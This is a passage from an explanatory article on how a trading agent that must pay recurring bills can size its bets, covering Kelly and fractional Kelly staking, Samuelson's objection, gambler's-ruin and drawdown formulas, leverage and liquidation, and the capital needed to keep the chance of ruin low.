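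Errors this large are common in short records. A Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of trading has a standard error of about 1, so an agent with a true ratio of 1 has about a one-in-six chance of a first-year record of 2 or better. The chance of a record at least double the true ratio is almost one in three if the true ratio is 0.5, and about one in a thousand if it is 3. Agents with small edges, which have the least to gain from large bets, are therefore the most likely to overbet by a factor of two. After four years the standard error falls to 0.5, but few small agents will have a record that long.

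Those odds apply to an agent that tests a single strategy. If it tests twenty and trades the one with the best record, it will probably overestimate by more, because it has selected for luck as well as skill. Thorp also expects estimates to be too high because a profitable strategy attracts imitators, whose money erodes the profit, and because rules and commissions change.

Underestimating volatility has the same effect. If an agent measures a volatility of 20% in a calm period and the true figure is 28%, the true variance is almost twice its estimate. Staking full Kelly then produces hardly any growth, even if the agent's estimate of the average return is correct.

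### Staking a fraction of Kelly

An agent can get most of Kelly's growth at much lower risk. Staking a fraction k of the Kelly stake gives k(2 − k) of the maximum growth with k times the volatility. Half Kelly gives 75% of the growth with 50% of the volatility, and quarter Kelly gives 44% with 25%. Drawdowns are also shallower. If the agent's estimate of the Kelly stake is twice what it should be, betting half the estimate gives the correct stake. Thorp reports that most of the gamblers and investors he knew preferred half Kelly, or something close to it, for its safety and comfort.

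Thorp also used deliberately conservative estimates of his edge. In early 1994 he tested a sports betting system with a $50,000 bankroll, using these estimates to size his bets by Kelly's rule. After 101 days he had won $123,000, against an expected profit of about $89,000. He thinks luck explains only part of the difference. One run of one system is weak evidence of how often such a test would succeed, but it shows that a bankroll can grow fast even with cautious estimates when the edge is real.

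In *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) describe fractional Kelly as ad hoc because it scales down every bet equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the risk of a large loss. Their method looks for the stakes that grow the bankroll fastest while keeping the chance of a chosen loss below a chosen limit. In their simulations, the bankroll grew faster than under fractional Kelly at the same level of risk. For one bet with two outcomes, their method also gives a fractional Kelly stake, so it only helps an agent that has several different bets to choose among.

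An agent with a year or less of results would do better to treat half Kelly as an upper limit than as a cautious choice. If its true Sharpe ratio is 1, there is a one-in-six chance that it has overestimated its edge from its record by enough to stake full Kelly or more while believing it is staking half.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against Kelly's rule for decades. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, Samuelson (2011) conceded that over enough bets, someone who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows their own taste for risk. But he denied that this makes the rule the right choice for both of them. Finishing ahead nearly every time may not compensate for a rare disaster, and how bad the disaster is depends on the person.

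Economists represent a taste for risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. Kelly's rule maximises average utility if that function is the logarithm of wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent to a bet that doubles or halves their money with equal probability, but many people would refuse it. Suppose instead that the utility of wealth w is −1/w. Losing half the bankroll then lowers utility by as much as gaining unlimited wealth would raise it. With the 53% coin, a gambler with this utility should stake 3%, half the Kelly stake of 6%, whether they make ten bets or ten million.

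Ziemba, who corresponded with Samuelson about the objection, accepts that it is correct but denies that it undermines the rule. He replies that no strategy can be best for every utility function, and that Kelly's supporters never claimed theirs was. He also agrees that a long series of good bets can end badly. He illustrates this with a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14% edge, which he ran 1,000 times with a starting bankroll of $1,000.

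| Result after 700 bets | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final bankroll | $18 | $145 |
| Median final bankroll | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs that ended above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

A 14% edge is huge by trading standards, yet 13% of the full-Kelly runs failed to make a profit. Half Kelly reduced that to under 5%, but it also eliminated almost all of the very large wins.

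*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) brings the two positions closer together. It studies investors with long horizons and a constant attitude to proportional gains and losses. It finds that unlikely outcomes do drive such an investor's choice, as Paul Samuelson argued, but that the investor always chooses a Kelly portfolio for some distorted set of odds. A cautious investor bets as though bad outcomes were more frequent than they are. In the coin example, the gambler who stakes 3% is following Kelly's rule for a coin that lands heads 51.5% of the time.

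Paul Samuelson's student Robert Merton found a closely related rule for sizing investments in 1969, according to the investment firm Elm Wealth (2017). Under Merton's rule, the best leverage is m/s² divided by the investor's aversion to risk. An aversion of 1 gives full Kelly, 2 gives half Kelly and 4 gives quarter Kelly. In practice, then, the dispute is about k, and Samuelson's objection is another reason to choose a value below 1.

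Kelly acknowledged limits to his theorem. He wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against being rich. He also described a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. That gambler should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average profit, because losses cannot reduce his future stakes. An agent that spends some of its profit on a bill and reinvests the rest falls between this gambler and the one in Kelly's theorem.

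### How long the long run is

Even someone who shares Kelly's goal may wait a long time to see the benefit of staking the Kelly fraction. Thorp compares stakes of 1%, 2% and 3% on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 2%. After 10,000 tosses, the gambler who stakes 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of either rival. Raising that chance to 98% takes 160,000 tosses, or about four and a half years for an agent betting every 15 minutes.

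*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, an article in *Management Science*, finds that how long Kelly's rule takes to prove superior depends heavily on risk. It can do so within a moderate number of bets when the risk is low, but it can take a very long time in risky ventures, such as undiversified speculation in small stocks.

Thorp replies that the choice matters even when its results are slow to appear. He imagines two games, with edges of 1% and 1.1%. It takes about two million bets before the better game has an 84% chance of being ahead, yet nobody would choose the worse one. This is a good reason to prefer Kelly over an equally risky stake with slower growth, but a weaker reason to prefer it over half Kelly, which gives up some growth to reduce risk.

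For an agent with bills to pay, a more useful measure is how long it must trade before it is likely to be ahead of its own starting point. From Thorp's formulas, the chance reaches 84% after 1/(S²(1 − k/2)²) years, with profits again measured above interest:

| Sharpe ratio | Quarter Kelly | Half Kelly | Full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 years | 7.1 years | 16 years |
| 1 | 16 months | 21 months | 4 years |
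| 2 | 4 months | 5 months | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 months |

Smaller stakes shorten the wait because they reduce volatility by more than they reduce growth. At half Kelly, an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs 21 months, not counting bills, but its bankroll would cover the middle bill for only 10 months.

### People who knew the odds

People can know their exact edge and still choose poor stakes. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for 30 minutes, long enough for about 300 tosses. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could stake any amount on either side and kept their final balance, up to $250. They learned of this limit only when a bet could take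 them to it.

Kelly's rule for this coin is to stake 20% of the bankroll on heads every time. Haghani and Dewey calculated that a player who staked a constant 10%, 15% or 20% would have a 95% chance of reaching the $250 limit. At a constant 5% or 40%, the chance is about 70%. Stakes of 5% are often too small to turn $25 into $250 in half an hour. At 40%, twice the Kelly fraction, long-run growth is slightly negative, and players who reach $250 do so through short-term swings in their bankroll.

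Only 21% of the players reached the limit, which the researchers counted as finishing with at least $200. A third finished with less than they started with, and 28% went bust, meaning they ended with under $2. The average payout was $91, but a player with a sensible constant stake could expect almost $240.

The average stake was 15% of the bankroll, well inside the sensible range, but players varied it erratically. Eighteen staked everything on a single toss. Others raised their bets after losses to try to win the money back. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once, and 29 players did so more than five times. Heads came up in 59.6% of the 7,253 tosses, so bad luck does not explain the results. Only five players had heard of Kelly's rule, and two of those still did poorly.

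The experiment probably exaggerates how recklessly people would bet their own savings. The $25 was a gift and, as Haghani and Dewey point out, not all the money the players had, so they had reason to take more risk than Kelly's rule allows. Players may also have made some of the all-in bets out of boredom. But neither reason can explain betting on tails, which loses money on average at any stake.

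A program can stake a fixed fraction every time without getting bored or chasing losses, so a trading agent could avoid the players' mistakes with a few lines of code that cap each order. It would still be at a disadvantage because, unlike the players, it wouldn't be told the true odds.

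## Calculating the risk of ruin before any bill is paid

Kelly's rule gives the fastest growth to an agent that can keep trading indefinitely, but some agents lose their money early. If an agent has no bills and keeps all its profit, its chance of ruin depends largely on whether it stakes a fixed dollar amount or adjusts its stakes to the size of its bankroll.

### Fixed stakes

Suppose the agent starts with $1,000 and bets $100 on every toss of the coin that lands heads 53% of the time. Its bankroll is then worth n = 10 stakes. With p and q again the chances of winning and losing a toss, let P(i) be the chance that an agent with i stakes reaches a target of N stakes before it reaches zero. After one toss it has either i + 1 or i − 1 stakes, so

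P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1)

Columbia University's *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, a set of lecture notes, rearranges this as

P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) × (P(i) − P(i − 1))

Each extra stake in the bankroll therefore improves the agent's chances by q/p times as much as the one before. Adding up these steps, from P(0) = 0 to P(N) = 1, gives

P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) ÷ (1 − (q/p)^N)

An agent that intends to trade forever has no target, so N grows without limit. If p is greater than q, (q/p)^N shrinks to zero, which leaves

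chance of ruin = (q/p)^n

If p is no greater than q, ruin is certain. For the 53% coin, q/p is 0.887, and an agent with ten stakes has a 30% chance of losing everything, even though every bet is in its favour.

Doubling the bankroll squares the chance of ruin, because losing $2,000 means losing $1,000 twice. At $100 a toss, the chance is 55% with $500, 30% with $1,000, 9% with $2,000 and 0.8% with $4,000. Halving the stake to $50 reduces the risk as much as doubling the bankroll, but it halves the average profit.

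### From coin tosses to trading profits

Trades win and lose varying amounts, so a trader needs a version of the formula that uses the average and the variance of its profit. Let m be the average yearly profit in dollars, s² its variance and w the bankroll. Then

chance of ruin = exp(−2mw/s²)

The coin formula leads to the same result. When the edge, E = p − q, is small, q/p is close to exp(−2E), so the chance of ruin is about exp(−2En). An agent that makes B bets a year of u dollars each has an average annual profit m of BEu and a variance s² of about Bu², so 2m/s² is about 2E/u. Multiplying this by the bankroll, w = nu, gives 2En again. UC San Diego's *MATH180C*, another set of lecture notes, proves the formula exp(−2mw/s²) for profits that fluctuate continuously around a steady average.

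The agent in the running example has a volatility of 20%, or $200 a year on $1,000. If it keeps its positions at a fixed dollar size, its chance of ever losing the whole bankroll is 0.7% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and less than 0.01% with a ratio of 1 or more. But those positions are too small to cover most of the bills. The Sharpe ratio S is m/s, so the formula can also be written as

chance of ruin = exp(−2S²w/m)

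The table applies this to an agent with $1,000 that makes its positions just large enough for its average profit to match one of the three reference bills. The agent doesn't pay the bill yet.

| Average profit per year | S = 0.5 | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 (low bill) | 12% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| $1,200 (middle bill) | 66% | 19% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| $14,400 (high bill) | 97% | 87% | 57% | 29% |

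Because the formula squares the Sharpe ratio, doubling the ratio reduces the risk as much as quadrupling the bankroll does. An agent that needs a given income therefore benefits more from extra skill than from extra capital.

If the fixed stake is k times the Kelly stake for the starting bankroll, the formula simplifies to exp(−2/k), whatever the Sharpe ratio. The chance of ruin is 13.5% at full Kelly and 1.8% at half Kelly. *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk* (Whelan, 2025) gives the example of an investor who wins 50.5% of even-money bets and always stakes 1% of the starting bankroll. That is the Kelly stake for the first bet, so the investor's chance of ruin is 13.5%.

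### When ruin comes, and how payoffs affect it

Most of this risk comes early. A lucky agent soon builds up a cushion of profit, and after that a fixed stake is small compared with its bankroll. Huang, in *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, gives a formula for the chance of hitting a level within a set time. Applied to ruin within t years, it becomes

exp(−2mw/s²) × Φ((mt − w)/(s√t)) + Φ(−(mt + w)/(s√t))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. An agent that starts with $1,000 and bets $100 once a day on the 53% coin has a 15% chance of ruin in the first three months and a 27% chance in the first year. Its chance of ever being ruined is 30%, so an agent that survives the first year has already passed most of the danger.

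At the same edge, trades that win rarely but pay a lot are riskier than even-money trades. Whelan's investor has an edge of 1%, stakes 1% of the starting bankroll each time and stops after tripling it. The chance of ruin is 13% with even-money bets, 34% if a win pays 2 to 1, and 64% if it pays 20 to 1. The variance of a 20-to-1 bet is about 20 times that of an even-money bet, which makes the exponent in the formula much smaller.

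The effect reverses for a losing strategy. With an edge of −1%, Whelan finds that the chance of ruin falls from 98% for even-money bets to 71% for 20-to-1 bets. The other 29% of investors making the 20-to-1 bets triple their money. An assessor who sees an agent triple its bankroll on a few big wins should therefore be slow to conclude that the agent has an edge.

### Stakes that follow the bankroll

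An agent that stakes a fixed share of its bankroll never reaches zero, because each loss takes only part of what is left. A more useful measure of risk is the probability that the bankroll ever falls to some fraction x of its starting value.

Each bet adds a random amount to the logarithm of the bankroll. Call the average of that amount g and its variance v. For the bankroll to fall to x times its starting value, its logarithm has to fall by ln(1/x). This is the fixed-stake problem again, with g in place of m, v in place of s² and ln(1/x) in place of w:

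chance of ever falling to x = exp(−2g × ln(1/x)/v) = x^(2g/v)

Thorp derives this formula in the chapter on Kelly's rule. Earlier versions of the chapter had the exponent wrong by a factor of two, so older quotations of the formula may contain the same error.

For an agent that trades continuously at a fraction k of the Kelly stake, g is S²(k − k²/2) and v is k²S². The Sharpe ratio cancels out, leaving

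chance of ever falling to x = x^(2/k − 1)

| Bankroll falls to | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the start | 21% | 51% | 80% | 93% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 50% | 79% |
| 25% | 0.006% | 1.6% | 25% | 63% |
| 10% | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% | 46% |

At full Kelly, the chance of ever falling to a given fraction of the starting bankroll equals that fraction. At twice the Kelly stake, the exponent is zero, so the bankroll is certain to fall to any given fraction eventually. Thorp also calculates the chance of doubling the bankroll before halving it, which is two in three at full Kelly and eight in nine at half Kelly. The same formula gives more than 99% at quarter Kelly.

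At a given k, a better agent is just as likely to halve its bankroll as a worse one, because an agent following Kelly's rule bets more if it has a better edge. But the better agent goes through the same gains and losses faster. With a Sharpe ratio of 3, it does so 36 times as fast as an agent with a ratio of 0.5.

An agent that stakes half Kelly expects a 12.5% chance of losing half its bankroll, but if its estimate of the edge is twice the true value, the chance is 50%. Staking quarter Kelly on the same estimate brings the chance back to 12.5%.

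These chances are for falls below the starting bankroll. Drawdowns, which are measured from the bankroll's highest point so far, are more common. An agent that trades forever will eventually suffer a 50% drawdown at any of these stakes, since one could begin at each new peak. At quarter Kelly, that drawdown will most likely come after the bankroll has grown to many times its original size.

### How a minimum trade size causes ruin

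A bankroll that shrinks from $1,000 to $5 can recover in theory, but an exchange may not accept the tiny orders the agent would need to place. Thorp points out that any minimum bet makes ruin possible, although the risk is negligible if the minimum is small compared with the starting capital. The risk may not be negligible for an agent that starts with little capital.

Suppose the smallest allowed order is $10 (actual minimums vary by venue) and full Kelly puts 20% of the bankroll into each trade. The agent then needs a bankroll of at least $50 to place a full-Kelly order. Half Kelly puts 10% into each trade, so it requires a bankroll of at least $100.

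| Starting bankroll | Full Kelly: fall that ends trading | Chance of that fall | Half Kelly: fall that ends trading | Chance of that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 50% | any loss | almost 100% |
| $1,000 | 95% | 5% | 90% | 0.1% |
| $10,000 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.0001% |

Half Kelly is much safer with $1,000 or more, even though the agent has to stop at a higher balance. An agent that starts with $100 and sticks to half Kelly can place one order of exactly $10, and if that trade loses money, its next order will be too small to place.

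A minimum order turns proportional staking back into fixed staking as the bankroll falls, which is when the agent most needs to reduce its bets. The agent could keep placing $10 orders, but these would be the full Kelly stake at $50 and twice the Kelly stake at $25, where growth stops. A sensible agent would therefore stop trading somewhere between $50 and $25. If it starts with $100 and trades $10 each time, it has a 13.5% chance of ever falling to $50.

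### Sudden jumps and forced liquidation

The formulas leave out sudden price jumps. An agent that only buys and uses no leverage can lose no more than it has put into a position, but a jump can wipe out an agent that borrows money to trade or sells short. Selling short means borrowing an asset and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. If an agent with a $1,000 bankroll shorts $1,000 of a coin and the price doubles, it has nothing left.

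With leverage, trading can end before the bankroll reaches zero. Brokers and exchanges protect the money they lend by requiring the borrower's own share of a position to stay above a set level, called the maintenance margin. If the share falls below that level, they sell some or all of the position, which is called liquidation. Thorp describes a company whose broker set the level at 30%. With leverage of 2, a 29% fall in price would have triggered a forced sale.

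If the maintenance margin is r and the leverage is f, the fall that triggers liquidation is

(1 − rf) ÷ (f(1 − r))

The next table uses an illustrative margin of 5% and a strategy with 20% volatility before leverage. The amount left is what remains if the exchange closes the position exactly at the trigger price and charges no penalty.

| Sharpe ratio | Leverage at full Kelly | Fall that triggers liquidation | Bankroll left, from $1,000 | Trigger at half Kelly |
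|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 37% | $79 | 79% |
| 1 | 5 | 16% | $211 | 37% |
| 2 | 10 | 5.3% | $474 | 16% |
| 3 | 15 | 1.8% | $737 | 8.8% |

High leverage triggers liquidation sooner but leaves more of the bankroll, provided the price moves gradually. In a sudden fall, the exchange may not find a buyer until the price is well below the trigger, and the agent can lose the rest. Even if the agent keeps some money, it no longer holds the position, so it doesn't gain if the price recovers.

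Adjusting its position more often also lowers the agent's risk of liquidation. With a Sharpe ratio of 3 and leverage of 15, an agent that adjusts once a day would face liquidation about once every two weeks, even if returns followed a bell curve. Adjusting every four hours would reduce that to less than once in ten years. But frequent adjustments don't help when the price jumps between trades.

The risk of such a jump adds to the chances calculated earlier. If a jump large enough to wipe out the agent happens once every ten years on average, the chance of one within three years is 26%. The agent can protect itself by limiting its leverage to the loss it is willing to accept divided by the largest jump it considers plausible. To keep half its bankroll through a 23% fall, like that of October 1987, it must keep its leverage to about 2.2 or less.

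That limit greatly reduces the income of skilled agents. With leverage of 2.2, a strategy with 20% volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 3 would average about $109 a month on $1,000, compared with $375 at half Kelly. That average would still just cover the middle bill. With a Sharpe ratio of 2, the strategy would average $72 a month and fall short of the bill.

### Choosing stakes to fit a risk limit

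In the risk-constrained method of Busseti and colleagues, the agent chooses a share α of its starting bankroll that it doesn't want to fall below, and the largest chance β it will accept of falling below that share. For example, an agent that accepts a 10% chance of losing more than 30% of its bankroll sets α = 0.7 and β = 0.1.

With several different bets available, there is no general formula for the chance of falling below α, and finding the best stakes under an exact limit is difficult. Busseti and colleagues replace the limit with a stricter condition that is easier to work with. Let R be the random factor by which one round of bets multiplies the bankroll. The condition is

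average of R^(−λ) ≤ 1, where λ = log β ÷ log α

To see why this works, set the starting bankroll to 1 and consider W^(−λ), where W is the current bankroll. This quantity rises when the bankroll falls, but the condition ensures that it doesn't grow on average. If the bankroll falls below α, the quantity exceeds α^(−λ), which equals 1/β. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a β chance of ever exceeding 1/β, so the bankroll has at most a β chance of ever falling below α.

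In the example λ is 6.46. The same condition limits falls of every other size, because the chance of dropping below any fraction x of the bankroll is less than x^λ, so the chance of losing half of it is at most 1.1%. For a single strategy traded continuously, λ corresponds to the exponent 2/k − 1 in Thorp's formula, so a λ of 6.46 means staking about 27% of Kelly.

The agent then solves this problem:

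maximise the average of log R, subject to the average of R^(−λ) ≤ 1

The stakes, including the share kept in cash, must add up to the whole bankroll, and none can be negative. Busseti and colleagues show that the problem is convex, which means that any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall. Standard software can therefore solve it reliably. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) uses the same condition to choose stakes on sports results.

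Busseti and colleagues' first simulation used 19 risky bets with 100 possible joint outcomes, including a few extreme gains and losses. They ran each set of stakes 10,000 times, for about 100 rounds each time. Risk in the table is the chance of losing more than 30% of the starting bankroll.

| Stakes | Growth per round | Calculated limit on risk | Risk in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 6.2% | none | 39.7% |
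| Risk-constrained, λ = 6.46 | 4.3% | 10% | 7.3% |
| Risk-constrained, λ = 5.5 | 4.7% | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| Fractional Kelly | about 3.5% | none | about 10% |

The calculated limit was somewhat stricter than necessary, so the researchers could loosen it and still keep the simulated risk below 10%. At that level of risk, the bankroll grew about a third faster with their stakes than with fractional Kelly. Fractional Kelly scales down the full Kelly stakes, so both concentrated the money on one bet, while the risk-constrained stakes spread more of it over other bets.

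The advantage over fractional Kelly disappeared in a second simulation, with returns more like those of a financial portfolio. Full Kelly had a 57% chance of losing more than 30%. The risk-constrained stakes again reduced this to about 10%, but fractional Kelly did essentially as well. In both simulations the researchers knew the true distribution of returns, which a trading agent has to estimate.

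The condition is still useful as a check on leverage because it can include sudden jumps. If an outcome would leave the agent with 10% of its bankroll, R^(−λ) for that outcome is about 2.9 million when λ is 6.46. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome per round would break the condition. The agent would then have to reduce its leverage, provided it had included the jump among the possible outcomes.

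## Adding the bill: how much capital keeps the agent running

An agent with no bill can avoid reaching zero by staking a fixed share of its bankroll. A fixed bill removes that protection because it takes a larger share of the remaining money after a run of losses. Researchers who study retirement spending have worked out how likely the money is to run out.

### How a fixed bill empties the account

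Let W be the current bankroll, w the starting bankroll and c the yearly bill. Let μ be the average yearly return on the whole bankroll and σ its volatility, both after any leverage. Over a short time dt, the bankroll changes by

dW = (μW − c)dt + σW dB

where dB is a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of dt. The average profit, μW, and the random part, σW dB, both shrink with the bankroll, but c does not. Once the bankroll falls below c/μ, the average profit no longer covers the bill, and the bankroll tends to fall even in ordinary months.

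An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 that stakes half Kelly earns 50% a year on average. If it pays the low bill of $240 a year, c/μ is $480, the bankroll whose average return equals the bill. A year's bill is 24% of a $1,000 bankroll, 50% of a $480 bankroll and all of a $240 one.

Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Valuation and Hedging of the Ruin-Contingent Life Annuity (RCLA)*, use this equation to price an insurance contract that pays a retiree an income for life once a reference portfolio runs out. They note that the portfolio can reach zero only because of the withdrawals, and that larger withdrawals make this more likely.

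### The chance of ever running out

In *Is Your Standard of Living Sustainable during Retirement?*, Milevsky and Robinson compare the starting bankroll with the cost of all future bills. Suppose a $20 bill is due in a year. Paying it takes $10 of the starting bankroll if the agent's trading doubles its money by then, or $40 if trading halves it.

Let H(t) be what one dollar, left in the account from the start, has become by time t. Paying bills at a rate of c then leaves

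W(t) = H(t) × [w − c × ∫ ds/H(s)]

where the integral runs from 0 to t. H(t) is always positive, so the agent runs out when the cost of its bills, measured in starting dollars, exceeds w. That cost can only rise over time. The chance of ever running out is therefore the chance that the total cost of all future bills is greater than the starting bankroll.

The total is random, but its distribution is known. Milevsky and Robinson cite a 1990 proof by the actuary Daniel Dufresne, which leads to

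chance of ever running out = P(G < 2c/(σ²w))

where G follows a Gamma distribution with shape 2μ/σ² − 1 and scale 1. A Gamma distribution with shape a and scale 1 has a density proportional to y^(a−1) e^(−y). Most spreadsheets can calculate the probability directly, for example with the function GAMMA.DIST.

The formula also follows from the equation for dW. Let ψ(w) be the chance of ruin from a bankroll of w. On average, this chance must stay the same from one moment to the next, since any predictable change would already be part of it. That requires

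(μw − c)ψ′ + ½σ²w²ψ″ = 0

Solving for the slope gives ψ′ proportional to w^(−2μ/σ²) × e^(−2c/(σ²w)). Substituting y = 2c/(σ²w) turns this into the Gamma density. If 2μ/σ² is 1 or less, the bankroll would not grow even without a bill, and ruin is certain.

Milevsky and Robinson's results provide a check. One of their retirees has savings worth 14 years of spending, all in shares with an average return of 8% after inflation and a volatility of 19%. The shape is 3.43 and the threshold is 3.96, so the chance of eventually running out of money is 67.3%, which matches their figure.

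Their other results show that safer investments can make ruin more likely. Keeping 20% of the savings in cash raises the chance of ruin to 75.5%, and keeping 60% in cash raises it to 99.1%. This retiree spends about 7% of the starting savings each year, while cash earns only 2%. Likewise, an agent whose bill is large compared with its bankroll can fail by betting too little as well as too much.

### Kelly staking with a bill

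An agent that stakes a fraction k of Kelly has an average return of kS² and a volatility of kS. If its bankroll earns no interest, the Gamma formula has shape 2/k − 1 and threshold 2c/(k²S²w). At full Kelly the shape is 1, and the formula simplifies to

chance of ruin = 1 − exp(−2c/(S²w))

At full Kelly, the bankroll's long-run growth rate is S²/2 a year. An agent that spends that fraction of its starting bankroll each year (c = S²w/2) has a 63% chance of ruin, whatever its Sharpe ratio. With a Sharpe ratio of 1 and $1,000, this spending comes to $500 a year, or about $42 a month. The growth rate applies to a bankroll that keeps all its profit, so an agent that withdraws this much has nothing left over to recover from early losses.

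At half Kelly the shape is 3. With x = 8c/(S²w),

chance of ruin = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2)

A 10% chance of ever running out corresponds to x = 1.10, so the agent needs a bankroll of about 7.3c/S². The next table gives the multiple of c/S² needed for other stakes and levels of risk.

| Accepted chance of ever running out | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Quarter Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
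| 10% | 19.0 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| 5% | 39.0 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| 1% | 199 | 18.3 | 13.7 |

At a 10% risk of ruin, moving from full to half Kelly reduces the capital needed by more than 60%. Quarter Kelly raises the requirement again, because the smaller bets earn too little to rebuild the bankroll quickly after paying the bill. It has a clear advantage only when the target risk is very low and the agent has enough capital to meet it.

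The multiples also give the runway an agent needs, meaning how long its capital could pay its bill if it earned nothing. At half Kelly and a 10% risk, that runway is 7.3/S² years, where S is the Sharpe ratio. That is 29 years at a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, just over 7 years at 1, 22 months at 2 and 10 months at 3.

### Capital for the three reference bills

The low, middle and high bills are $20, $100 and $1,200 a month. At half Kelly, with a 10% chance of ever running out, they require these bankrolls:

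| Sharpe ratio | Low bill | Middle bill | High bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7,000 | $35,000 | $418,000 |
| 1 | $1,740 | $8,700 | $105,000 |
| 2 | $440 | $2,200 | $26,000 |
| 3 | $190 | $970 | $11,600 |

With $1,000, the agent can pay the low bill at this level of risk if its Sharpe ratio is 2 or more. It needs a ratio of about 3 to pay the middle bill, and it cannot pay the high bill. Doubling the Sharpe ratio cuts the required capital to a quarter, while halving the bill cuts the required capital only by half.

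Interest would reduce these amounts, especially for the weakest traders. If the account paid 4% a year on the whole bankroll, the required capital would fall by about 43% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, 15% with a ratio of 1 and 4% with a ratio of 2. Money held on an exchange may earn nothing, so the figures below also exclude interest unless noted.

Turning the calculation round gives the largest monthly bill that $1,000 can support with a 10% chance of ever running out:

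| Sharpe ratio | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Quarter Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1 | $3 | $3 |
| 1 | $4 | $11 | $10 |
| 2 | $18 | $46 | $41 |
| 3 | $40 | $103 | $91 |

At half Kelly, the agent can support a bill of about 28% of its average profit at the start, whatever its skill. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 initially averages $42 a month on $1,000 but can commit to spending only $11 of it. It needs the remaining $31 to build a reserve while the bankroll is still small.

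An agent with $1,000 that takes on a reference bill anyway has the following chances of ever running out at half Kelly:

| Sharpe ratio | Low bill | Middle bill | High bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 30% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9% | over 99.9% |

With a Sharpe ratio of 2, the agent's average profit at the start is $167 a month, well above the middle bill of $100. The agent therefore meets Qu and colleagues' condition that expected revenue must cover costs, but it still has a 43% chance of ruin. If early profits raise its bankroll to $2,000, that chance falls to 12%, but if early losses reduce it to $500, the chance rises to 86%.

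All these figures assume that the agent knows its true edge. Suppose it believes its Sharpe ratio is 2, holds capital worth 22 months of bills, as that ratio requires, and stakes half Kelly. If its average return is really half what it believes, its true ratio is 1 and its stake is full Kelly. Its chance of ruin is then 67% instead of the planned 10%, because it has too little capital for its skill and also bets too much of it.

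### Browne's danger zone

A large enough bankroll removes the risk, because the agent can stop trading and pay the bill from interest. With a bill of c and an interest rate of r, this takes a bankroll of c/r. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Drawdown under Constant Consumption* (Angoshtari, Bayraktar and Young, 2016) calls this the safe level. At 4% interest, it is $6,000 for the low bill, $30,000 for the middle bill and $360,000 for the high bill.

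In *Survival and Growth with a Liability*, first published in 1997, Browne (2011) calls the region below this level the danger zone, where no trading policy can eliminate the risk of ruin. Above the safe level, an investor can avoid ruin with certainty and concentrate on growth, for example by keeping c/r in cash and trading only with the rest.

An investor in the danger zone would naturally try to reach the safe level before going bankrupt. Browne proves that no policy gives the best possible chance of doing so, although some come as close to it as the investor likes. Bayraktar and Young (2006) explain in *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Borrowing Constraints* that the difficulty arises near the safe level. As the bankroll approaches c/r, an investor who wants to avoid ruin should take less and less risk, and the bets become so small that the bankroll never reaches it.

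An agent whose bankroll earns no interest has no safe level. Even with interest, the safe level depends on the bill staying constant. An earlier paper by Browne, *Optimal Investment Policies for a Firm With a Random Risk Process*, studies a firm with unpredictable cash flows and finds that no investment strategy can eliminate its risk of bankruptcy. An agent whose token use or model prices fluctuate is in a similar position.

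### The policy that minimises the chance of ruin

An agent in the danger zone can still choose the stakes that make ruin least likely. If it holds π dollars in a strategy that, before leverage, has an average return of m above interest and a volatility of s, its bankroll changes by an average of rW + mπ − c a year, with a variance of s²π².

A larger position raises both the average and the variance. To minimise the chance of ever being ruined, the agent should choose the position with the highest ratio of average change to variance at every level of its bankroll, a result that Bayraktar and Young take from work by Pestien and Sudderth in 1985. The ratio is

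(mπ − (c − rW)) ÷ (s²π²)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

π = 2(c − rW)/m

The average profit from this position, mπ, is twice the part of the bill that interest does not cover. A smaller position earns too little to get ahead of the bill, and a larger one increases the variance faster than the profit.

Without interest, the position becomes 2c/m, a fixed number of dollars that stays the same whatever the bankroll. The agent earns 2c a year on average and pays c, leaving an average profit of c with a standard deviation of 2c/S. Putting these into the ruin formula for fixed stakes gives

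chance of ruin = exp(−S²w/(2c))

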